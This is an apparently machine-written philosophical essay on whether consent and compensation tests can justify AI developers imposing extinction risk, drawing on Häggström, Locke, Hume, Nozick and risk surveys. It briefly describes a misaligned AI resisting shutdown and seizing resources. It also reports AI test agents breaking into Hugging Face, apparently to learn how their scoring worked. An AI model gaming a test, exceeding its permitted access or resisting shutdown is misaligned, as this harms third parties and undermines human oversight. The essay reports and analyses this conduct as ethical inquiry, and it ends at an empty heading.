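# Consent and compensation tests for imposing extinction-level AI risk

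## What do consent and compensation tests ask of AI developers?

Consent tests and compensation tests are standards for judging whether one party may expose others to danger. A consent test requires that the people in danger agree, or at least that they would agree under suitable conditions. A compensation test requires that the gains be large enough to make up for the losses. People usually apply these standards to ordinary hazards such as surgery, factories and roads, which harm some people while the rest survive and can dispute the harm. The developers of very powerful artificial intelligence may be creating a hazard that could kill everyone, including people who have never heard of the project.

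In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

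Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a language model named GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a benefit, a useful product for many millions of people, against a possible catastrophe. But the passengers know their odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability of disaster for a new AI model. The stakes are also vastly larger in Altman's case. And the driver asked the passengers for permission, while Altman had asked very few, perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives were at risk. Häggström thinks all of these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. That seems right about permission. The larger stakes are less clear-cut, because a defender of the gamble would point out that the technology might do enormous good, far more than saving five minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 the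 same month without a global catastrophe, but that does little to answer Häggström, who objects to a policy of building ever more capable systems and not only to that one model.

### Why some researchers fear extinction, and how likely they think it is

Häggström's version of the argument for extinction risk starts from the claim that engineers can build, perhaps soon, a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. Unless they also give it goals that fit human welfare, which researchers call alignment, it may pursue something else. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a machine with the wrong goal would have reason to resist people and take what they need to live. It would not need a robot body, because it could act through the internet or persuade humans to act for it.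 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that such a system could design biological viruses and launch devastating cyberattacks, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The best-known estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published machine-learning researchers since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median answer of 1,321 researchers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean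 had risen to 18.3% (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2026). About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The question also groups extinction with disempowerment that people would survive. The difference matters greatly for consent and compensation, because disempowered survivors could still complain or be compensated.

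The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, rather than extinction alone. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction caused by AI within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than that.

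Individual estimates scatter much more widely:

- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it the most likely outcome, as he told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.
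- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the industry, a figure that appears in the notes to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a sceptic's essay.
- The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another leading figure in the field.

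Hinton calls a 10% risk within a decade a reasonable estimate but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their answers came to about 10%. He thinks the models largely repeat what people have written, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

People who think the risk is negligible also have arguments. Klainerman doubts that AI can keep improving itself without new ideas from humans. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a working pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, so an attempt would probably fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained to the same outlet that the prediction is too vague to test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and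 found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop its own drives. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

None of this gives developers a number they could simply announce to the public. A developer who puts the risk at 0.01% and a neighbour who puts it at 50% do not even think they are discussing the same gamble.

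### The terms, with a factory as the example

Suppose a factory stands beside a hundred houses, and its owner wants to install a tank of pressurised gas. The tank would raise the factory's profits by $1 million a year, but it would also bring noise and a small chance of an explosion. Each household would need $3,000 a year in compensation to be no worse off.

Installing the tank is a **risk imposition**, an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm. The owner has imposed the risk even if the tank stands for fifty years without incident. Häggström gives a larger example, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project looked into whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged this very unlikely but could not quite rule it out, and the test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught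 fire, but on the evidence available in 1945, the people in charge took a chance with everyone's life. Consent and compensation tests have to deal with this kind of risk, which depends on what the decision-maker knows at the time.

A household gives **actual consent** when it agrees, in words or by conduct, while informed and free to refuse. The owner does not get actual consent if he hides the safety report or threatens to evict a tenant who will not sign. **Hypothetical consent** is the agreement a person would give under stated conditions. If one family is abroad and the owner cannot reach them, he might reason that they would agree if they had read the report, or if they did not know which house was theirs and so how close they lived to the tank. These two conditions can produce different answers, so anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent has to say which one they mean.

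A change is a **Pareto improvement** if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the owner pays every household $4,000 a year, each ends up $1,000 better off and he keeps $600,000. If he pays nothing, the households lose, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. The **Kaldor-Hicks test** is less strict, because a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay. The owner's $1 million could cover the households' combined loss of $300,000, so the tank passes even if he pays them nothing.

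It also matters when the tank is judged. It can be judged **ex ante**, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or **ex post**, by what actually happens to them. A household that receives $4,000 a year may have better prospects than before. But if the tank explodes and destroys the house, the household is far worse off, and the money does not come close to covering the loss.

Each of these comparisons needs a **baseline**, the situation with which the project is compared, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. The unpaid households lose if the baseline is a street with no tank, but they may gain if it is a street where a rival firm would have put up a bigger one. Häggström suspects that AI companies reason in a similar way when they say that someone else will build the technology if they do not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, compares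 advanced AI with a future in which many other dangers threaten to wipe humanity out anyway.

### A project with a 2% chance of killing everyone

Suppose a company can choose whether to start a project that has a 2% chance of killing everyone at once, including the company's own staff, and a 98% chance of doubling everyone's income for life. The gamble happens once, and everybody knows the odds. Nobody survives the bad outcome injured or bereaved. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 160 million, although the actual number will be either zero or eight billion.

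The figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development if the extinction risk were below 2%, but other people set different thresholds. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) models a similar trade of higher consumption for survivors against a chance that nobody survives. He describes the yearly risk figures in his simplest model as "completely made up".

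The stipulated case leaves out some things that a real project might involve, such as longer lives and repeated risks. Jones finds that much larger risks become bearable if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Häggström points out that a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and for its competitors' models as well. After 35 such gambles, humanity's chance of having survived them all would be below one half.

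To obtain actual consent, the company would have to explain the 2% risk to each of eight billion people, as the taxi driver did with his passengers, and get each person's agreement while leaving them free to refuse. Critics object that giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. A company that relies on hypothetical consent doesn't have to ask anyone, but it has to specify the conditions for agreement and show that people would agree under them. The conditions might be that people know the odds but not whether they are rich or poor, young or old.

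The conditions matter because people in different positions can judge the same gamble differently. Doubling income adds $1,000 a year for a person who lives on $1,000 and $200,000 for a person who lives on $200,000, while both face the same chance of death. Jones expects people on low incomes to be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. The highest risk a person would accept also depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to them.

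For an ex ante Pareto improvement, the company must show that nobody's prospects are worse than at the baseline and that somebody's are better. Each person has to weigh a 98% chance of double income and a 2% chance of death against life without the project. An ex post test requires examining the two possible outcomes separately, one in which everyone is richer and one in which everyone is dead.

A gamble can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test even if some people lose from it. To apply the test ex ante, the company would add up what the people who welcome the gamble would pay for it to go ahead, then check whether the total covers what the people who dread it would want in return for accepting it. To apply it ex post, the company would have to identify the winners and losers in each outcome and a payment that the winners could make to the losers.

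### Why the answers can differ

Consent concerns who may decide, and compensation concerns who ends up worse off, so a decision can satisfy one without the other. Suppose the taxi driver jumps the gap without asking and lands safely. Everyone arrives five minutes early and nobody is worse off, but the passengers can fairly complain that the decision was theirs to make. If they had agreed to the jump and the car had crashed, they would have lost everything, but the driver would have had their permission.

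In the factory case, too, compensation is possible without consent. The owner could install the tank overnight and give every household $4,000, leaving each one better off financially though none had agreed. Häggström's case against the AI companies is partly an objection to this lack of consent, which a promise to make everyone richer would not answer. Even if their plans succeed and nobody dies, he expects them to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform the rest of society, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone.

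Consent and compensation are connected because payment can persuade people to consent. A household that would refuse the tank for nothing may accept it for $4,000 a year, and the payment then matters partly because it won the household's agreement. The Kaldor-Hicks test removes this connection because it requires only that the owner could pay. If the owner doesn't pay, the household has neither the money nor the reason it would have had to agree.

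## Has anyone consented to AI extinction risk, and could they?

Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts a risk of extinction from AI. If people have consented at all, they must have done so indirectly, for instance by using AI products. Some critics think people couldn't consent even if a company asked them, because nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do.

### What valid consent requires

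Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise be a serious wrong. Without it, as IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) points out, the same act may be battery or theft. Because consent has this power, ethicists and lawyers attach conditions to it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists free will, true beliefs, mental capacity, an intention to consent and adequate attention. Four conditions matter most for AI risk:

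- **Information.** The person knows what might happen, including the worst of it, and knows either the odds or that nobody has reliable odds.
- **Understanding.** The person grasps what those outcomes would mean for them.
- **Freedom to refuse.** The person can say no without a crippling penalty, and saying no protects them from the risk.
- **A specific object.** The person agrees to a particular act by a particular party, and not to whatever that party decides to do next.

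A company can hardly claim that the public has knowingly accepted the risk if people inside the industry think the public does not recognize what is coming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that he saw no "wider recognition in society of what's about to happen", a remark quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026). *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's own views and not the company's, describes a common expectation in the technology industry that humans will lose their primacy in the world, and finds that people mostly leave this expectation unsaid. The companies have not hidden the danger entirely. Meta's chief AI officer warned on social media that people could lose control of self-improving systems, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but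 not everyone will have seen the post.

People may be able to understand the risk well enough to consent without knowing how AI works. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Story of AI Might Be This* reports that Amodei has also admitted that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. That is alarming, but a patient can agree to take a drug without understanding pharmacology, as long as she understands that it might kill her. More paperwork would not necessarily help, since Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* reports that hospital consent forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them. A developer would do better to tell people in one sentence that the project may kill them and everyone they know, and that nobody can say how likely this is.

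Freedom to refuse is much harder to provide. A patient can avoid an operation by declining it, but a person who declines to use a chatbot is as exposed to extinction as its most enthusiastic user. Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the future would arrive "in a way that is impossible to ignore". He meant changes to society and the economy, but the same is true of the risk. A company could honour one person's refusal only by abandoning the project for everybody, which would give each person a veto.

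Consent also depends on what people are asked to accept, which could be the release of one model, the training of its successor, or an open-ended effort to build machines that surpass humans at everything. Someone who accepts the risk from one model has not accepted the risk from its successors. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that companies ask people how they would adjust such a machine but never whether it should exist. Its example is Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, which convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model, Claude. The participants may well have improved those principles, but they did not agree to a risk of extinction by doing so.

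### Does using AI products count as consent?

ChatGPT reached 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Some people conclude from numbers like this that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing, because anyone who objected could have chosen not to use their products.

Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, rejected this argument in 2024. She wrote that consent normally means informed consent, and that much of the public does not know the downsides of these systems, such as the energy they use. She also argued that people often adopt a technology under pressure, and said she would not be on the social network X if it did not matter for her job. Even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, she added, it does not count as consent to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms humans across the board.

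Samuel's last point is the most important, because it applies even to people who are well informed and under no pressure. A safety researcher might use Claude every day, know the published risk estimates and be easily able to do without it. She has agreed to Anthropic's terms of service and perhaps helped to pay for the next model. A critic might call her complicit, but she can contribute to a risk without consenting to it, just as a motorist who buys petrol helps to warm the climate without consenting to have her house flooded. The point about pressure is weaker. Most people use email partly because their employers expect it, and few would say that this invalidates every agreement with an email provider.

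Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people can consent merely by going about their lives. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), used **tacit consent**, agreement that a person gives through conduct without stating it, to explain how a government could have authority over people who had never promised to obey it. In Locke's view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels freely on its roads has tacitly agreed to obey its laws for as long as they enjoy those benefits.

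David Hume replied in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

Hume's objection applies more strongly to AI, since nobody can escape a planet-wide risk by emigrating. Locke's theory does not help the companies much either. He thought that a person who had given only tacit consent could end the obligation by giving up the property and leaving, but someone who gives up the benefits of ChatGPT by closing their account is still exposed to the risk.

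Silence or conduct can sometimes count as agreement. A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, he can treat their silence as agreement, because they know what he is asking, they have time to answer, and they would lose little by objecting. No AI company has asked its users a comparable question about extinction, so their continued use of the product cannot count as agreement to that risk.

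### Users and bystanders

Developing a product may endanger bystanders who, unlike its users, have not agreed to anything. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, gives the example of a self-driving car. The buyer signs forms that protect the manufacturer from much of the blame if something goes wrong, but a pedestrian hit by the car has signed nothing. Green observes that there is no consent form for the public when someone creates a technology that might kill them.

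The same person can be both a user and a bystander. A safety researcher is a user when she asks Claude to check her code and a bystander when Anthropic trains its next model. A farmer who has never used a computer is only a bystander, but extinction would kill them both.

A lack of consent doesn't settle whether imposing a risk is permissible. Pedestrians have never consented to the risk from cars, yet most people think driving is permissible. If they are right, something other than each pedestrian's actual consent must justify the risk. A defender of AI development could look for a similar justification, but would have to give up the claim that the public has agreed to the risk.

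In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack did real harm to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any of it. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

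In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti uses the break-in to argue for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The break-in is weak evidence about extinction, since the agents were attacking a company's computers and not trying to kill anyone, but it clearly happened without consent. Hugging Face works in the AI industry, but it did not agree to a break-in by hosting other people's models. Customers' acceptance of OpenAI's terms could not have covered the attack either, because it happened during a test. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a system can now be dangerous during the test itself. If he is right, a company that waits until release to ask for consent has already exposed people to the danger.

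### Can anyone consent to a system nobody can predict?

Yampolskiy has long compared AI development with research on human subjects. Yampolskiy (2013) noted that the law bans or restricts some medical and psychological experiments because they might harm their subjects. Ten years later, in the magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he accused AI companies of running "an experiment on 8 billion people", none of whom, he thought, had consented.

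A company could in principle answer the complaint that nobody has consented by asking everybody. The stronger claim is that asking would be useless, because nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Yampolskiy supports the premise about prediction in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, where he claims to prove that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) give the intuition in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, arguing that a person who could work out everything a superintelligence would do to reach its goals would have to be as intelligent as the machine.

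He told The Great Simplification that unpredictability also undermines safety testing. An engineer who builds a flight-booking tool can check that it never books a departure later than the date on which the traveller must arrive. Nobody can write a similar list of checks for a machine that invents new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. The argument against consent then goes as follows:

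1. To give informed consent, a person must know what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can predict what a superintelligent system will do.
3. Therefore nobody can give informed consent to its creation.

But a person can fail to predict actions and still know a good deal about outcomes. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that she will lose. To consent to surgery, a patient needs to know what the operation might do to him, but he doesn't need to predict each movement of the surgeon's hands. Yampolskiy's proof concerns specific actions, so the argument needs the further premise that nobody can say anything useful about the range of outcomes.

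Hunt and Yampolskiy say that our ability to explain, predict and verify AI is limited at best, and that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. That may be a good reason to refuse the risk, but it does not show that a person is unable to consent to it, since patients routinely consent to treatments on the basis of probabilities.

Suppose, though, that nobody can give even rough probabilities. A similar case in medicine would be a woman with terminal cancer who volunteers for the first human trial of a drug after her doctors tell her that nobody knows how likely it is to shorten her life. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025) discusses a related argument by Daniel Villiger about treatments that may transform a patient so deeply that she cannot foresee what her life afterwards will be like. Villiger argues that her ignorance does not necessarily invalidate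 her consent, even though no doctor could tell her what to expect.

Taylor is less permissive in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that ignorance can undermine a person's consent even when her decision is autonomous, meaning that it is her own. This is a serious problem for the chatbot user who has never heard of extinction risk. It is less of a problem for the cancer patient, because she knows exactly which facts are missing, her doctor is withholding nothing, and she has no false belief about the gamble she is taking.

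In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Etye Steinberg (2024) considers AI products that change how they operate after the user has accepted the terms, so that the user cannot know what she has agreed to. He calls this radical ignorance. He argues that people also face it in other settings and still seem able to consent, provided that institutions protect their autonomy. Imperfectly informed consent can then be valid. But his argument concerns products and services that people sign up for, and extinction risk also falls on people who sign up for nothing.

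The cancer trial suggests some of what consent to uncertainty would require. The patient should be told the worst possible outcome and that there are no reliable odds. Independent reviewers should have judged the plan a reasonable gamble, and the researchers should have set dose limits and stopping rules. She should be able to refuse without losing her ordinary care. AI companies could provide the honest warning and the outside review. They could also promise to stop at certain warning signs, although Yampolskiy would doubt that they could recognise the signs in time.

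A patient's consent to an operation still counts even though he can't withdraw it while under anaesthetic. Similarly, an informed adult who was free to refuse could validly accept an unknown chance of dying from AI, even though he could not withdraw after an uncontrollable system had escaped, and Yampolskiy's argument does not rule this out.

A volunteer can accept the risk of a cancer drug that endangers only her, but she can't accept a risk for anyone else. If the drug might also start a plague, the hospital could not rely on her consent, even if she had read the form carefully.

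### Children and others who cannot consent

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Some older children could understand a good deal about the risk, but a two-year-old could not understand enough to consent, even with honest disclosure. Adults in a coma or with advanced dementia cannot consent either.

Doctors and researchers ask parents for permission as a substitute for a young child's consent. This permission has limits because parents are supposed to use their authority for the child's good. They may enter a child with leukaemia in a trial of a risky drug if it offers the best hope of survival, but they may not volunteer a healthy child for a dangerous trial to earn money for the family or to benefit strangers.

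Whether AI development resembles the leukaemia trial depends on how a child would fare without it. A parent whose child is dying of a disease that AI might soon cure could reasonably think the gamble worthwhile. But most children can expect many decades of life without superintelligence. Their parents would need a strong reason to risk those decades, and a higher family income doesn't seem like one.

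Parents would disagree about whether to accept the risk, and one couple's permission could not cover another couple's children. Governments make decisions that bind children, but they do so through public authority, without the children's consent. People not yet born have no parents to ask. Even a company with signed consent from every competent adult on Earth would need some other justification for risking children's lives.

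## Does requiring everyone's consent rule out too much?

A motorist who drives past a primary school puts the children at a small risk of death. None of them has consented, and their parents have given no permission on their behalf, yet few people think the motorist should turn back. Critics of the consent requirement use cases like this to argue that it proves too much, meaning that it would forbid many things that are clearly permissible:

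1. It is wrong to expose anyone to a risk of death, however small, without their consent.
2. Driving a car, flying over houses, running a power station and introducing most new technologies expose people to a risk of death without their consent.
3. So if step 1 is true, all of these activities are wrong.
4. They are not all wrong.
5. Therefore step 1 is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would deny step 4. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that a person who makes toast runs a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Someone who took step 1 seriously could therefore hardly do anything, even make toast. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

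Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the objection to defend AI development. He points out that people who drive to work may run somebody over and people who stop to chat may pass on the flu, and concludes that the risk of killing others can't settle whether to build advanced AI. He is right that step 1 is false, but a critic of the AI companies doesn't need a premise that strong. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd can't defend himself by pointing out that motorists also kill pedestrians. The critic needs a narrower principle that permits driving and making toast but requires consent for a project that might kill everyone.

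Decker also claims that anyone who argues about which probabilities are acceptable has conceded to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. This doesn't follow, because a person can hold that we have a right against serious dangers but not trivial ones, and still deny that large benefits to strangers would justify violating that right. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to build an account of acceptable risk from rights alone, counting the rights of people who take risks as well as those of the people they endanger.

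### Eight billion vetoes

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticised attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but a dam or power station is built for the whole district or not at all, so a right to refuse would give each person a veto over the project. Hansson thinks it is unrealistic to give everyone such a veto. He also thinks it is wrong to call anything less informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

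Hansson also objected that engineers often can't identify precisely whom a project will affect. This is hardly a problem for extinction risk, which affects everyone alive. He objected, too, that a request for consent asks people to accept or reject a finished plan when they should have helped draw it up. That objection applies fully here, since a public that can only say yes or no to a company's plan can't propose a slower one.

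Häggström wants AI companies to seek consent, but in *Full speed ahead!* he concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would be "tantamount to a blanket prohibition", which he thinks goes a little too far. He would settle for a solid majority of the world's population.

Giving everyone a veto would also reward people for withholding consent. If a company needed eight billion signatures, the last person to sign could demand a billion dollars, even if she thought the project a good idea. Others might refuse out of spite or because they had misread the question. One such refusal seems a poor reason to block the project for everyone else.

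Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher who strongly defended individual rights, did not think that people must always get consent before acting in ways that could harm others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) observes that it may be impossible to identify the victim in advance, or to reach him if he is known. Sometimes it is possible but extremely difficult, as when the man has gone into a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. If the act is valuable enough, Nozick thinks it may be permissible to go ahead and compensate the victim afterwards.

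This doesn't help AI companies much. Asking everyone would be expensive but possible. At one minute per person, 100,000 interviewers could ask eight billion people in 167 eight-hour days. The main obstacle is that some people would refuse, and Nozick explicitly leaves refusal out of the factors that excuse a failure to get consent. Compensating people afterwards would not work either. Nozick admits that risks of death raise the hardest issues and considers paying the victims' estates, but extinction would leave nobody to make the payments or inherit them.

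### Exempting tiny risks

The most obvious way to narrow the principle is to exempt very small probabilities. Häggström says he would not object if the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of killing the passengers, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. He adds that crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo, for example, helped to start the First World War.

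The exemption deals well with particle accelerators. Before the physics laboratory CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN responded in a safety review that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other astronomical bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. If that reasoning is sound, the risk was negligible and CERN did not need anyone's consent.

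Driving is a harder case because a single trip is very unlikely to kill anybody, but road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 6,700. Yann LeCun puts the risk from AI at under 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which would make AI less likely to kill a given person than a year of ordinary traffic. Exempting each car journey while assessing AI development as a whole would mean comparing one trip with an entire industry.

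Nozick recognised that a thousand acts may each be too safe to worry anyone but together present a serious danger. He thought banning them all was too strict, since some could go ahead harmlessly, but he saw no easy way to decide which. He also doubted that a believer in natural rights could find a principled cutoff for acceptable risk. In that tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to work out a minimum risk.

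A small probability of harm does not always excuse an act. Smith imagines a man with 100,000 revolvers, one of which contains a single bullet. The man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the risk is one in 600,000. A rule that exempted risks below one in 500,000 would allow this, but most people would think the neighbour had a serious complaint even if he slept through it unharmed.

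Smith argues that if making toast led to a neighbour's death, people would ask how it could have happened, and the answer would involve faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death from the revolver would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith calls the shooting a "normal" outcome in this sense, though a rare one, and suggests that people have a right against acts that could harm them as a normal outcome.

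This idea is attractive for AI because nobody has a reliable probability of extinction. If Häggström is right about how a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would behave, human extinction would be a normal outcome of building one. People who see AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off would call extinction a freak accident, like the toaster fire. Smith's account doesn't settle which camp is right, but it changes what they must argue about from how probable extinction is to whether it would need a special explanation.

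Any exemption for tiny risks must also account for the number of people in danger. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He hesitates to forbid such a risk on that basis alone, because philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. But he would forbid the risk from current AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

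### Exempting risks that people impose on one another

Motorists endanger other people, but most of those people also drive, ride in buses or order goods delivered by lorry. The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return. Hansson later developed a related idea of fair exchange.

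On this view, AI development needs everyone's consent even though driving does not. A farmer who has never used a computer imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's engineers. She may benefit if the technology succeeds, but that does not give her the freedom to take similar risks with the engineers' lives.

The exemption doesn't fully cover driving, though. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident never gets the adult freedoms she supposedly traded her safety for. It makes little difference that the adults around her faced the same danger when they were young.

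Even if mutual risks were exempt, several other activities would still need consent, including research on dangerous pathogens. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, apparently after the virus escaped from a laboratory on the floor below hers. Her own work posed no similar risk to the virologists. CERN's collider experiments would also need consent, because the people living nearby do not impose a similar risk in return.

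Nuclear deterrence is mutual for the United States and Russia, but Samoa, which has no nuclear weapons, could still suffer badly from a war between them. Geoengineering would also mainly affect bystanders. Its best-known form would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. A few governments could do this on their own and alter the rain that farmers everywhere depend on. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to advanced AI in the literature on consent.

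### Requiring consent only for the worst cases

Instead of listing exemptions, a defender of consent could start from what seems special about AI and apply the principle only there.

Nobody can opt out of extinction-level AI risk, but that doesn't distinguish it from several other risks. A person can't opt out of the risk of nuclear war or of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, and in most places she can't avoid the risk from traffic. Staying indoors would mean giving up most of her life, and a lorry could still crash into her home.

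Irreversibility distinguishes extinction from ordinary risks even less well, since the death of one pedestrian is also irreversible. A defender might reply that extinction is irreversible for humanity as a whole, because no survivors could learn from the mistake and do better. That is a real difference, but it comes from the fact that everybody dies rather than from irreversibility itself.

A person who faces a 2% chance of death faces the same 2% whether or not her neighbours share it, but she can have more to object to if they do. A mother who accepts a risk to her own life usually expects her children to survive her. If the same event would also kill them, along with everyone who might remember her or carry on her work, she has more to lose. Decker argues that extinction is nothing special, because everyone is going to die anyway and extinction only changes when. But a murderer also only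 brings forward a death that was coming, and nobody accepts that as a defence. Decker's argument also leaves out much of what people care about, including the survival of their children and their work.

The table shows how each version of the principle applies to six activities. "Yes" means the activity would still need everyone's consent. The AI column assumes the invented 2% project, and some of the other entries are rough judgements.

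| Version of the principle | AI project with a 2% risk | Driving | Particle accelerators | Nuclear deterrence | Dangerous pathogen research | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt tiny risks | Yes | No for one trip, yes for all traffic | No | Probably | Disputed | Probably |
| Exempt mutual risks | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply only if nobody can opt out | Yes | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
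| Apply only if the harm is irreversible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply only if everyone could die together | Yes | No | Yes, if the fears had any basis | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Apply only if everyone could die together and the risk is not tiny | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Only the last version comes close to singling out AI. The entries for deterrence and pathogens are uncertain because a nuclear war or an engineered plague might kill billions but would probably leave survivors. If AI sceptics are right about the probability, the AI entry in that row also changes to "No".

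A "Yes" outside the AI column doesn't always count against the principle. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and many of them would welcome the conclusion that deterrence requires the world's consent. Scientists have disagreed for years about whether some pathogen experiments should be done at all. Driving is a much better counterexample, because even people who campaign for safer roads rarely think that every motorist wrongs every pedestrian.

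The last version of the principle still has an odd consequence. Suppose one company's project has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a rival's has a 2% chance of killing everyone except ten scientists at an Antarctic research station. The principle would require the first company to get consent from all eight billion people, but it wouldn't require the rival to get anyone's. Ten survivors might matter a great deal for the future of the species, but they can't make that much difference to what a company owes everyone else.

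### The people who would die during a halt

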